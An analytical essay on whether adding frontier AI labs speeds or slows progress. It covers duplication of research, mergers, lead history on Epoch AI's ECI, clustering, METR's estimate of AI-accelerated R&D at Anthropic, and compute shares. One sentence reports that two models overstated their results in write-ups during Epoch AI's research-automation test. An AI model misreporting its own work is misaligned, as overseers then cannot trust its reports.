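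Labs can make up the loss only if they can raise the share of their computing power that they use for research. A lab could triple a 10 per cent share, but not a 40 per cent share. In Gan's results, competition raises the share 4.5-fold when a third lab joins and 1.9-fold when a fourth does. Labs dividing a fixed stock of chips would need increases of only 1.5-fold and 1.3-fold at those steps, even with no leaks. A fifth lab brings no further increase, so it would slow every lab down if they were dividing a fixed stock without leaks. This comparison is rough because Gan's labs bring their own chips and might choose different research shares if they had to divide a common stock.

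The example also assumes that every lab discovers something different. If two labs run the same experiment, neither gains anything when the other's result leaks. So s should count only findings new to the lab that receives them, and s can be low even in a field with few secrets.

### How much research "steps on toes"

Economists have tried to measure how much research effort goes to waste when more people work at the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a standard formula from growth economics:

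growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. A lower λ means that researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect.

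*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ at 0.75, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Gan's square-root rule amounts to a λ of 0.5 for computing power. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average of only about 0.2.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Gain in pace from doubling research | Gain from tripling it |
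|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No duplication | 100% | 200% |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 68% | 128% |
| 0.5 | Gan's model | 41% | 73% |
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves | 15% | 25% |

Estimates vary widely around the average of 0.2. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measured research effort by labour, and lower values in studies that covered only rich countries. They also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals may have been more willing to publish some results than others. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), many studies in this field count patents as the output of research. Patent counts are a poor measure of how fast AI models improve.

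Data from AI labs can't yet give a value for λ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the return to AI research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. When both grow at steady rates, this ratio equals λ/β in the formula above. A ratio of 1 is equally consistent with λ and β both being 0.75, in which case doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by 68 per cent, and with both being 0.2, in which case it raises the pace by 15 per cent.

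A low λ can count for or against the view that a crowded field wastes effort. *Estimating Idea Production* interprets the average of 0.2 as a sign that research is hard to do in parallel. If this is because separate organisations unknowingly repeat each other's work, a merger could recover much of the loss. But if the number of useful things to try at once is limited, a merged lab would face the same limit. With a λ of 0.2, splitting one lab's research three ways would reduce its pace by only 20 per cent even with no leaks, compared with 42 per cent under the square-root rule. The published averages are consistent with either explanation.

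Theories of mergers depend on similar details. Denicolò and Polo, in *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation*, show that a merger can increase innovation by preventing duplication. An earlier model did not allow for this because it assumed that the merged company would split its research budget evenly among its old research units, even though concentrating the money might work better. They find that a merger is more likely to help if the companies' projects are highly correlated and the returns to research do not diminish too quickly. A λ of 0.2 would mean that returns diminish very quickly.

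*The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1987) gives conditions under which the number of companies does not affect innovation. In its model, each company can run several projects and makes a profit only if no rival also succeeds. An extra project then pays off only if every other project fails, no matter who runs the others. Suppose each project costs $1 billion and has a 20 per cent chance of producing a $10 billion prize. A fourth project has an expected value of $1.02 billion, slightly more than its cost, but a fifth has an expected value of only $0.82 billion. The industry therefore runs four projects, whether one company runs all of them or four companies run one each.

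Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the 'Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms'*, disputes that this result holds in a wide range of situations. The result fits frontier AI poorly in at least one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic have had comparable models at the same time and both still attract paying customers.

### Scarce researchers and thin profits

More labs also compete for the same experienced people. In August 2026, Google DeepMind lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). They left to launch a start-up, Discovery Loop. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that others, including the co-lead of Google's Gemini models, had gone to competing labs, and that Gemini 3.5 Pro was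 months behind schedule.

The delay was probably partly a cause of the departures, not just a result of them. In June, weeks before Dean left, Kahn (2026) reported in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that the lab's releases were coming more slowly than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune lists frustration with Google's position in the race among the reasons for leaving, along with the appeal of shares in rivals that had yet to go public. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, points to problems inside the lab. Axios adds that several employees had resigned over Google's April deal with the Pentagon.

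A researcher who changes employers stays in the field but leaves projects unfinished, takes months to settle into a new team, and sometimes has fewer chips to work with. Lambert (2026), in *RSI's human factors*, thinks repeated turnover without a plan has stifled xAI, but that Meta was right to break up the team behind its Llama models and start again. Trammell mentions economic growth models in which technology would advance far faster if researchers never left to start competitors, as AI systems doing research presumably would not.

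Labs can also train new people, so the supply of researchers is not fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled each year from 2022 to 2024. But a new graduate can't immediately replace someone who has run a frontier training project.

According to the argument about thin profits, competition can deter investment because a lab must pay for a model before it can sell access to it. Suppose developing a frontier model costs each lab $10 billion, and customers together would pay $25 billion more than it costs to serve them. Two equal labs would each earn $12.5 billion, enough to cover development, but three would each earn about $8.3 billion and lose money. Investors who expect a third lab to enter may therefore refuse to fund a second.

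Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) uses similar reasoning to explain why rising training costs should reduce the number of projects, though not necessarily to one. As long as revenue is more than double the cost, there is a reason for a second project to enter. The second project may still be wasteful, because two labs then spend $20 billion to serve customers that one lab could have served for $10 billion.

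Price competition also reduces what labs can earn. In July 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that the median open-weight frontier model was about 15 per cent cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and that the cheapest was about 90 per cent cheaper. He asks whether rapid copying will slow innovation and concludes that competition tends to speed it up, noting that OpenAI had halved the cost of running its models. The pressure on prices had not stopped large investments by then. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is about three times its 2025 budget.

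### One Western project or several

Forethought, a research organisation, considers the most extreme way to stop dividing the effort, in which governments merge all Western projects to build AGI or close all but the leading one. Since nearly all these projects are American, the analysis mostly compares one American project with several.

Forethought expects the pooled computing power to speed up the single project. But a central project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean less innovation. China might also try to slow the United States down in response, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Forethought doesn't estimate the size of these effects or conclude whether the single project would be faster overall. It tentatively prefers several projects because it thinks a single one would concentrate too much power.

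Merging labs would not remove all rivalry, since teams inside one project could still race each other. Forethought also describes a compromise that would keep the largest training runs together. The central project would do only pre-training and safety testing, then give several private companies access to models close to its best. The companies would train these models further and sell them.

AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* supports mergers for the opposite reason. It argues that companies with few or no competitors are less likely to believe they are in a race, so merging them would make it easier to slow AI down. The two ideas are compatible, because a merged lab might be able to move faster than any lab today and still choose not to.

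One reader of Forethought's analysis replied that centralising would slow progress massively, and gave nuclear fusion as an example. The reader said that many groups worked on fusion in the 1960s and learned quickly, but that progress became very slow once funding was concentrated on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor. Another reader objected that fusion also needed better magnets and materials, and that the difficulty of the problem may have led to centralisation instead of the other way round. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is weak evidence about mergers because there was little earlier American work on a bomb to merge.

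A better argument against a single project is that it might be badly run. Hiring, debugging and the choice of experiments all affect a lab's speed, and nobody knows in advance which lab will do them best. Suppose that management multiplies a lab's pace by a number between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value equally likely. A single lab averages 1, while the best of three averages 1.25. In the fixed-stock illustration, dividing the chips among three labs that learn half of each other's findings cuts each lab's pace to 82 per cent of a single lab's. The best of the three would then average about 1.02 times the single lab's pace, so its better management would be just enough to offset the division.

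These numbers are invented, but differences between real labs may be large. Lambert suspects that better organisation is one reason leading Chinese labs keep up with far fewer resources. A single project would also have no rival to show how far it had fallen behind.

### Limits on what one project can absorb

Pooling resources helps only if the combined project can use them. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many of them there are, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Most models of AI research leave out this limit, so in them enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

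Trammell proposes that effective research is limited by either the supply of researchers and chips or the technology for dividing up and combining their work, whichever is scarcer. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many chips are available. Researchers also need to avoid repeating each other, learn from each other's results and fit those results together. Better tools can loosen these limits. Trammell's example is Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents, which let one research project use more computing power at once.

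Suppose a project can make good use of only 60 units of computing power at a time. If two labs with 50 units each merge, 40 of their 100 units go unused. Splitting the merged lab again would therefore reduce the research each lab can do by a sixth, not by half. If the merged lab had 60 units or fewer, an even split would reduce it by half. Two separate labs must also each wait for their own experiments to finish, so a ceiling makes division less harmful but doesn't make it an advantage.

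Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. The limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress becomes more important if AI systems take over research and the number of "researchers" suddenly grows many times over. Hardly anyone has tried to measure this limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and seeing at what group size the extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

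### Independent bets

Several labs can also be useful because nobody knows which method will work. Suppose four untested methods each have an independent 25 per cent chance of success. If four labs each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 68 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if they all try the same one. A merged lab could also reach 68 per cent by trying all four, provided a quarter of its resources is enough to test each method and its managers don't put all the resources into their favourite.

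Large organisations do miss important ideas. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind language models, yet Google Brain and DeepMind missed the importance of those models. If those two had been the only labs, the bet that OpenAI made on ever larger language models might have come much later.

Smaller labs have contributed methods too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives two examples from DeepSeek. MLA reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and GRPO trains a model by trial and error with less computation. A lab with few chips has a strong reason to look for such savings, and a merged lab with plenty of chips might not have looked as hard.

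The benefit disappears if all the labs take the same approach, and SSI's Ilya Sutskever thinks most of them have. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the success of scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Denicolò and Polo would also expect a merger to help most when projects are correlated. Sutskever has an interest in this argument, since SSI presents itself as the lab that does something different.

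Sutskever also argued that testing a new idea doesn't require the largest amount of computing power. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that helped start the current boom, used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. Patel replied that people adopted the transformer widely because it kept working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. He also accepted that more computing power helps a lab build the best system. So dividing the world's chips among more labs may do little to slow the discovery of new methods but still delay the best models that use them.

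SSI had raised $3 billion by then, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that large labs spread their research over many projects and kinds of data, which fragments it. If so, part of the division that people blame on the number of labs already happens inside the largest ones, and merging them would not necessarily end it.

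## The view that a few leading labs set the pace

If the same few companies always build the best models, a tenth or twentieth lab may neither speed up nor slow down progress at the frontier. On this view, competition among the leaders sets the pace, and most newcomers sell cheaper versions of what the leaders could already do. The record since 2023 and the gap between the leaders and recent entrants both give this view considerable support. Its supporters also expect the leaders to stay ahead, because most of them work close together in the San Francisco Bay Area and because they can use better models in their own research than anyone else can buy.

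### Who has held the lead

Only three companies have held the top ECI score since OpenAI released GPT-4. The table combines each company's consecutive records in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 to show how long each lead lasted, even if the company replaced its own best model several times.

| Lab in the lead | From | Record-setting models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 |
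| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
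| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 84 (to 1 September) |

OpenAI led for 80 per cent of this time, Anthropic for 16 per cent and Google DeepMind for 4 per cent. The lead has since moved, but only within the same group. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, above the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

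Several of these leads would last somewhat longer if only statistically significant changes counted, as Epoch AI notes.

Every date in the table could have been the same without the other developers, but only if the three leaders learned nothing from them and felt no pressure from them. A list of records can't show whether they did.

The same data gives a rough idea of how much progress depends on a single leader. After GPT-4, OpenAI set twelve more records in the period covered by the table, and other developers took a median of about 100 days to match each one. The shortest wait was 38 days, for GPT-4o, and the longest was 216 days, for o3, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days. So if OpenAI had closed in 2024 and everyone else had carried on as before, the frontier might have been about three months behind. The true delay could be longer, since other labs borrowed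 ideas from OpenAI, most obviously training models to reason at length. The first model from another developer to beat o1-mini came from DeepSeek, which has never held the overall lead.

On this view, the number of labs still matters, but only among the few leaders. Losing one of two close rivals could change the pace a great deal, while losing the twelfth lab might not change it at all. Similarly, in Gan's model the third lab has a large effect and the fifth has none.

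New labs can also join the leading group. Anthropic was founded in 2021, took the top score three years later, and now shares the lead. It's hard to predict which of today's small labs, if any, will do the same.

A leading lab also loses its lead in about six months unless it keeps improving its models. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of the 156 models Epoch AI tracked when Anthropic released it in February 2026. It later ranked 42nd of 248, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*. By mid-August, models from Moonshot, Alibaba and xAI had all passed it.

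### How far the newcomers trail

Thinking Machines' Inkling and Inkling-Small had been out for three months in October 2026, when they scored 25 and 26 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The top five entries scored between 54 and 58. Those figures come from FutureSearch, which forecasts when new labs will produce frontier models. Even an open-weight model from Xiaomi, a Chinese company best known for phones, scored 46.

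Part of that gap exists because the leaders had released new models since July. But Thinking Machines was already far behind when it released the Inkling models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had come out six days earlier, and Artificial Analysis gave it 47 in September, on a slightly earlier version of the index.

The gap is easier to convert into time using the ECI. Inkling-Small scored 150.2, about 12 points below the record, or ten or eleven months of progress at the recent rate. That put it roughly level with GPT-5, from August 2025. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 143.1 in June 2026, a level the frontier had passed 14 months earlier. Older labs don't always do better. Mistral has released models since 2023, but its Medium 3.5, from April 2026, was about 16 months behind.

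Amazon's latest model, Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is a more ambiguous case. The Rundown AI reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that the model passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much to run, and Amazon is selling it as an inexpensive American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. The result suggests that some companies counted as frontier labs are not trying to reach the frontier, though it doesn't show what Amazon could build if it aimed for the best score regardless of cost.

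A late start matters less for a company with enough money. By September 2026, five months after its first release, Meta's new lab had a model, Muse Spark 1.3, that scored 48 on the Intelligence Index. That was five points behind the joint leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI had risen even faster in 2023 and 2024. Neither company has held the ECI record, but both came close enough that the leaders could not safely ignore them.

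Most newcomers don't have Meta's resources. FutureSearch pushed its forecast for Safe Superintelligence back by a few months after considering how hard it is for challengers to match the established labs' scale. If the cost of a competitive model keeps rising, the number of labs can grow for years without adding a contender for the lead.

### What the Bay Area adds

When people say that the largest cluster sets the pace, they may mean a group of labs in one area. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their head offices in San Francisco, and several other labs are less than an hour's drive away. On this view, researchers who live near each other exchange knowledge through friendships, parties and job changes, so each lab there advances faster than it would elsewhere.

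California courts generally refuse to enforce non-compete clauses, which in many other places can stop an employee from joining a rival. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer (2006) found that computer industry workers in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 per cent more often than the average for comparable workers in their sample. Rates were also high elsewhere in California, which fits the explanation that state law makes it easier to change jobs.

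A researcher who changes labs can't take the old employer's files but still remembers which methods failed, so the new employer can skip those experiments. In the earlier illustration with a fixed stock of chips, such leaks made up for much of the time that three labs lost by working separately. If researchers in a cluster often change jobs, dividing the work among its labs should waste less time than dividing it among labs on different continents.

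*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Enrico Moretti, 2021) is the best-known measurement of the benefit. Moretti followed 109,846 American inventors and compared the patents each produced in cities with more or fewer inventors in the same field. In computing, the ten largest clusters contain 69 per cent of American inventors. Inventors produced modestly more patents after moving to a larger cluster. Doubling the size of the cluster raised an inventor's output by about 5 per cent. Moretti estimated that spreading inventors evenly across the country would reduce total patents by about 11 per cent.

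By the same estimate, working in a cluster a tenth as large would reduce output by about 14 per cent, equivalent to losing seven weeks of work a year. That loss could decide a close race between two leaders, but it is too small to explain why Thinking Machines, which is in San Francisco, trails by most of a year. Moretti measures output by patents, so the estimate excludes any methods that labs keep secret.

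Economists disagree about whether knowledge spreads more easily over short distances. In 1993, Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson found that patents came from the same metropolitan area as the patents they cited at least twice as often as the location of similar research would predict. Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean repeated the test in 2005 with more closely matched technologies and found little sign of the effect within the United States. Some of the original result may have appeared only because people who work on the same narrow problem tend to live in the same places.

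Steven Klepper explained clusters differently, based on the histories of Detroit and Silicon Valley. In his account, successful companies produce capable employees, who leave to found their own companies and usually stay nearby. The new companies do well because of what their founders learned in their old jobs, and would not necessarily do worse in another city. Frontier AI fits this account quite well, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines.

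The scores give only partial support to the idea that the place itself makes labs faster.

| Lab | Head office | Best ECI score by 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | Beijing | 157.3 |
| Google DeepMind | London | 157.1 |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | 156.4 |
| xAI | Palo Alto | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | 155.2 |
| Meta | Menlo Park | 155.2 |
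| Z.ai | Beijing | 152.0 |
| Thinking Machines | San Francisco | 150.2 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | 147.8 |
| Nvidia | Santa Clara | 143.1 |
| Mistral | Paris | 142.5 |

The top two labs are in the same city, but the other four Bay Area labs in the table scored below both Moonshot and Alibaba. Without OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic, the region would have no clear advantage. Hangzhou has two strong labs, which are about five or six months behind the record despite having less access to advanced chips.

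London is harder to classify. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, but it counts Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it. The lab is based in London and held the record twice in 2025, though many of the people who build its Gemini models work in California. Its success shows that a leading lab can run much of its work from outside the Bay Area, but not that it could do without the Bay Area.

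Even if the cluster does speed up research, that is weak evidence about how many companies there should be, because Moretti counts inventors, not employers. A start-up that hires ten researchers from OpenAI and rents an office nearby leaves the cluster the same size, as does a merger in which nobody moves away. A new lab enlarges the cluster only if it attracts people who would otherwise have worked somewhere else or in another field.

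### Research with unreleased models

The largest cluster can also mean the few companies with the most capable in-house models, wherever their offices are. For some time before a lab sells access to a new model, its own researchers can use it to write code, run experiments and look for faults in training runs. If this helps them finish the next model sooner, they can also start using that model sooner, so a small lead could grow with each round. A lab can widen the gap by keeping its strongest model to itself for longer.

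The advantage depends on how much better the models a lab uses are than the models its rivals can buy. Suppose a lab's unreleased model makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI. If the best model on sale makes a rival's research 1.8 times as fast, the lab gains a little over one month on the rival each year. If the best model on sale makes the rival's research only 1.2 times as fast, the lab gains eight months a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why selling a model soon after training it gives away most of the advantage, since every customer gets the same help, including companies training their own models.

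Labs already use their models heavily in this way. In March 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cited a report in TIME that Claude wrote 70 to 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic used to develop future models. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aimed to have AI systems that could do the work of research interns by September 2026, and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. The lead of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has since said that GPT-6 Astra moved plans forward by six months. These statements come from companies that have an interest in impressing customers and investors, and some describe plans that may not be met.

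It is also difficult to estimate how much AI coding speeds up research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. A simple formula illustrates the reasoning. If code accounts for half of the inputs to research and the other inputs stay the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If code accounts for a third, it multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two.

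Kwa's estimate depends on a line of code being as useful as it was before 2025, and would be too high if AI agents write longer programs for the same purpose. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a related problem with the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported from its Mythos model in April. People may use AI for low-value tasks they would not otherwise have done, such as making extra charts, so producing four times as much may not contribute four times as much to the next model.

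### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better approach is to measure whether the models are improving faster. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined staff surveys, headcounts, training compute and the scores of both released and unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

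METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether an answer is right. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

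Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

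METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without that help, rather than twice. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

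Some of Anthropic's progress may have come from catching up. Anthropic's best model was more than three points behind OpenAI's on Epoch AI's scale at the end of October 2025, but slightly ahead by June 2026. Closing that gap accounts for about a fifth of the 15.6 points Anthropic gained over those months. A lab that is behind can sometimes advance by adopting methods that already work elsewhere, which is no longer possible once it has the lead.

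The evidence for the estimate is also hard to check. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR states that the redactions removed more than half of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the case.

At the same time, METR reviewed Anthropic's own account of the risks in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion about publicly released models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

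In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the assessment as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without needing human researchers, could be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation and allows that the estimates could be wrong or that labs could still hit a bottleneck. Experts disagreed about the likely course well before these results. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop on the question. Some observers expected automated research to bring very rapid progress, while others saw AI as one more software tool for researchers.

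### Whether the leaders are pulling away

A company can speed up without pulling ahead of its competitors. If Anthropic had doubled its pace while OpenAI had not sped up, Anthropic would have gained about a year on OpenAI by October 2026. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40 per cent of the cost per task. OpenAI has probably sped up too, or Anthropic's gain is smaller than METR's central estimate. In either case, the two companies were still close after a year in which both used AI heavily in their research.

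Even so, both could be moving away from everyone else. Muse Spark 1.3's score in September makes a complete break unlikely so far, since Meta was only five points behind them. But public indexes cover only released models, so they wouldn't show whether two labs with equal products had very unequal unreleased models.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) casts doubt on how much of the research the models could do alone. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups.

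Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't establish whether they would have invented it. One task also can't represent all of AI research, and both of the weaker models had successors within months.

These results are compatible with METR's. A model that can't invent a good training method may still save researchers a lot of time by programming their ideas and running the tests. Research would then go faster, but people would still supply the ideas, and a lab with better internal models would have less of an advantage over a lab with better researchers. That could change quickly if models learn to supply good ideas.

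If researchers in San Francisco constantly carry ideas from one lab to another, no lab there should be able to keep a discovery to itself for long, and a lab with better internal models would lose part of that advantage when staff leave. Effective secrecy can let a leader pull ahead, but labs then gain less from being near each other. Anthropic evidently thinks secrecy still matters, since it told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

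## Do new labs add computing power or divide a fixed supply?

Each new lab brings its own chips in Gan's model, but takes them from other labs in the earlier illustration with a fixed stock. Real labs fall somewhere between, depending on how quickly chip makers and data-centre builders increase supply in response to new money. In early 2026 these suppliers could not keep up with demand and rents rose sharply, but by November some companies had more servers than they needed.

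### Computing power at the five largest labs

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second with an Nvidia H100's. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

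Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, they probably had less than half of the world's operating supply. In September 2026, Epoch AI published fuller estimates for the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows these as shares of the world's operating supply, using Epoch AI's main estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents.

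| Lab | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of operating supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The five labs together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the 16 million in operation. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, and the 16 million figure assumes that installation takes three months. If it takes six, only about 12 million were running, and the five labs would have had 51 per cent. A longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, so the five labs' share would be somewhat below 51 per cent.

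Computing power is spread much more evenly than the lead. By computing power, the effective number of developers among these five is 4.5, close to the maximum of 5. Meta had more than four-fifths as much computing power as Anthropic, but Meta has never held the top ECI score.

More than half of the world's AI chips were probably used for something other than the leading labs' models. Some ran smaller labs' models or open-weight ones, and others were used to generate images, support biology research or select the posts and advertisements people see. A new lab can therefore get chips without taking any from a leading lab, if it outbids a company that would have used them for advertising.

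### From gigawatts to chips

Labs rarely disclose how many chips they use, but OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert electrical capacity into a number of chips.

An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, and other computing equipment raises this to about 1,450. At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts can run 1.3 million H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so the same electricity could supply 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does not know OpenAI's exact mix of chips, so it assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling six weeks to six months earlier, which allows time for installation.

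Epoch AI estimates a 10 per cent chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other needs of the building, in which case OpenAI had only just over 1 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, which supports the main estimate. For the end of 2024, however, calculating from spending gives a result about a third higher than calculating from power.

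Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it is based on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less by relying heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips.

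Epoch AI's central estimates are that Google DeepMind uses 46 per cent of the chips its parent company has running and that Meta's lab uses 52 per cent of Meta's, but both figures involve a lot of guesswork. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Google DeepMind cannot use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic, so in this case two frontier labs divide one company's supply.

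### How a new lab can create new capacity

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so one lab's growth does not always come at the expense of other users. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

Some of this growth depends on orders from labs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes four- or five-year contracts in which a lab rents 50 megawatts or more at once. A cloud company can use such a contract to borrow for the chips on good terms, because the lab's payments will cover the debt. Smaller labs mostly rent for one to three years, so they are more likely to compete for capacity that would exist anyway. Some, however, have begun to sign longer contracts and pay more than a fifth of the price in advance.

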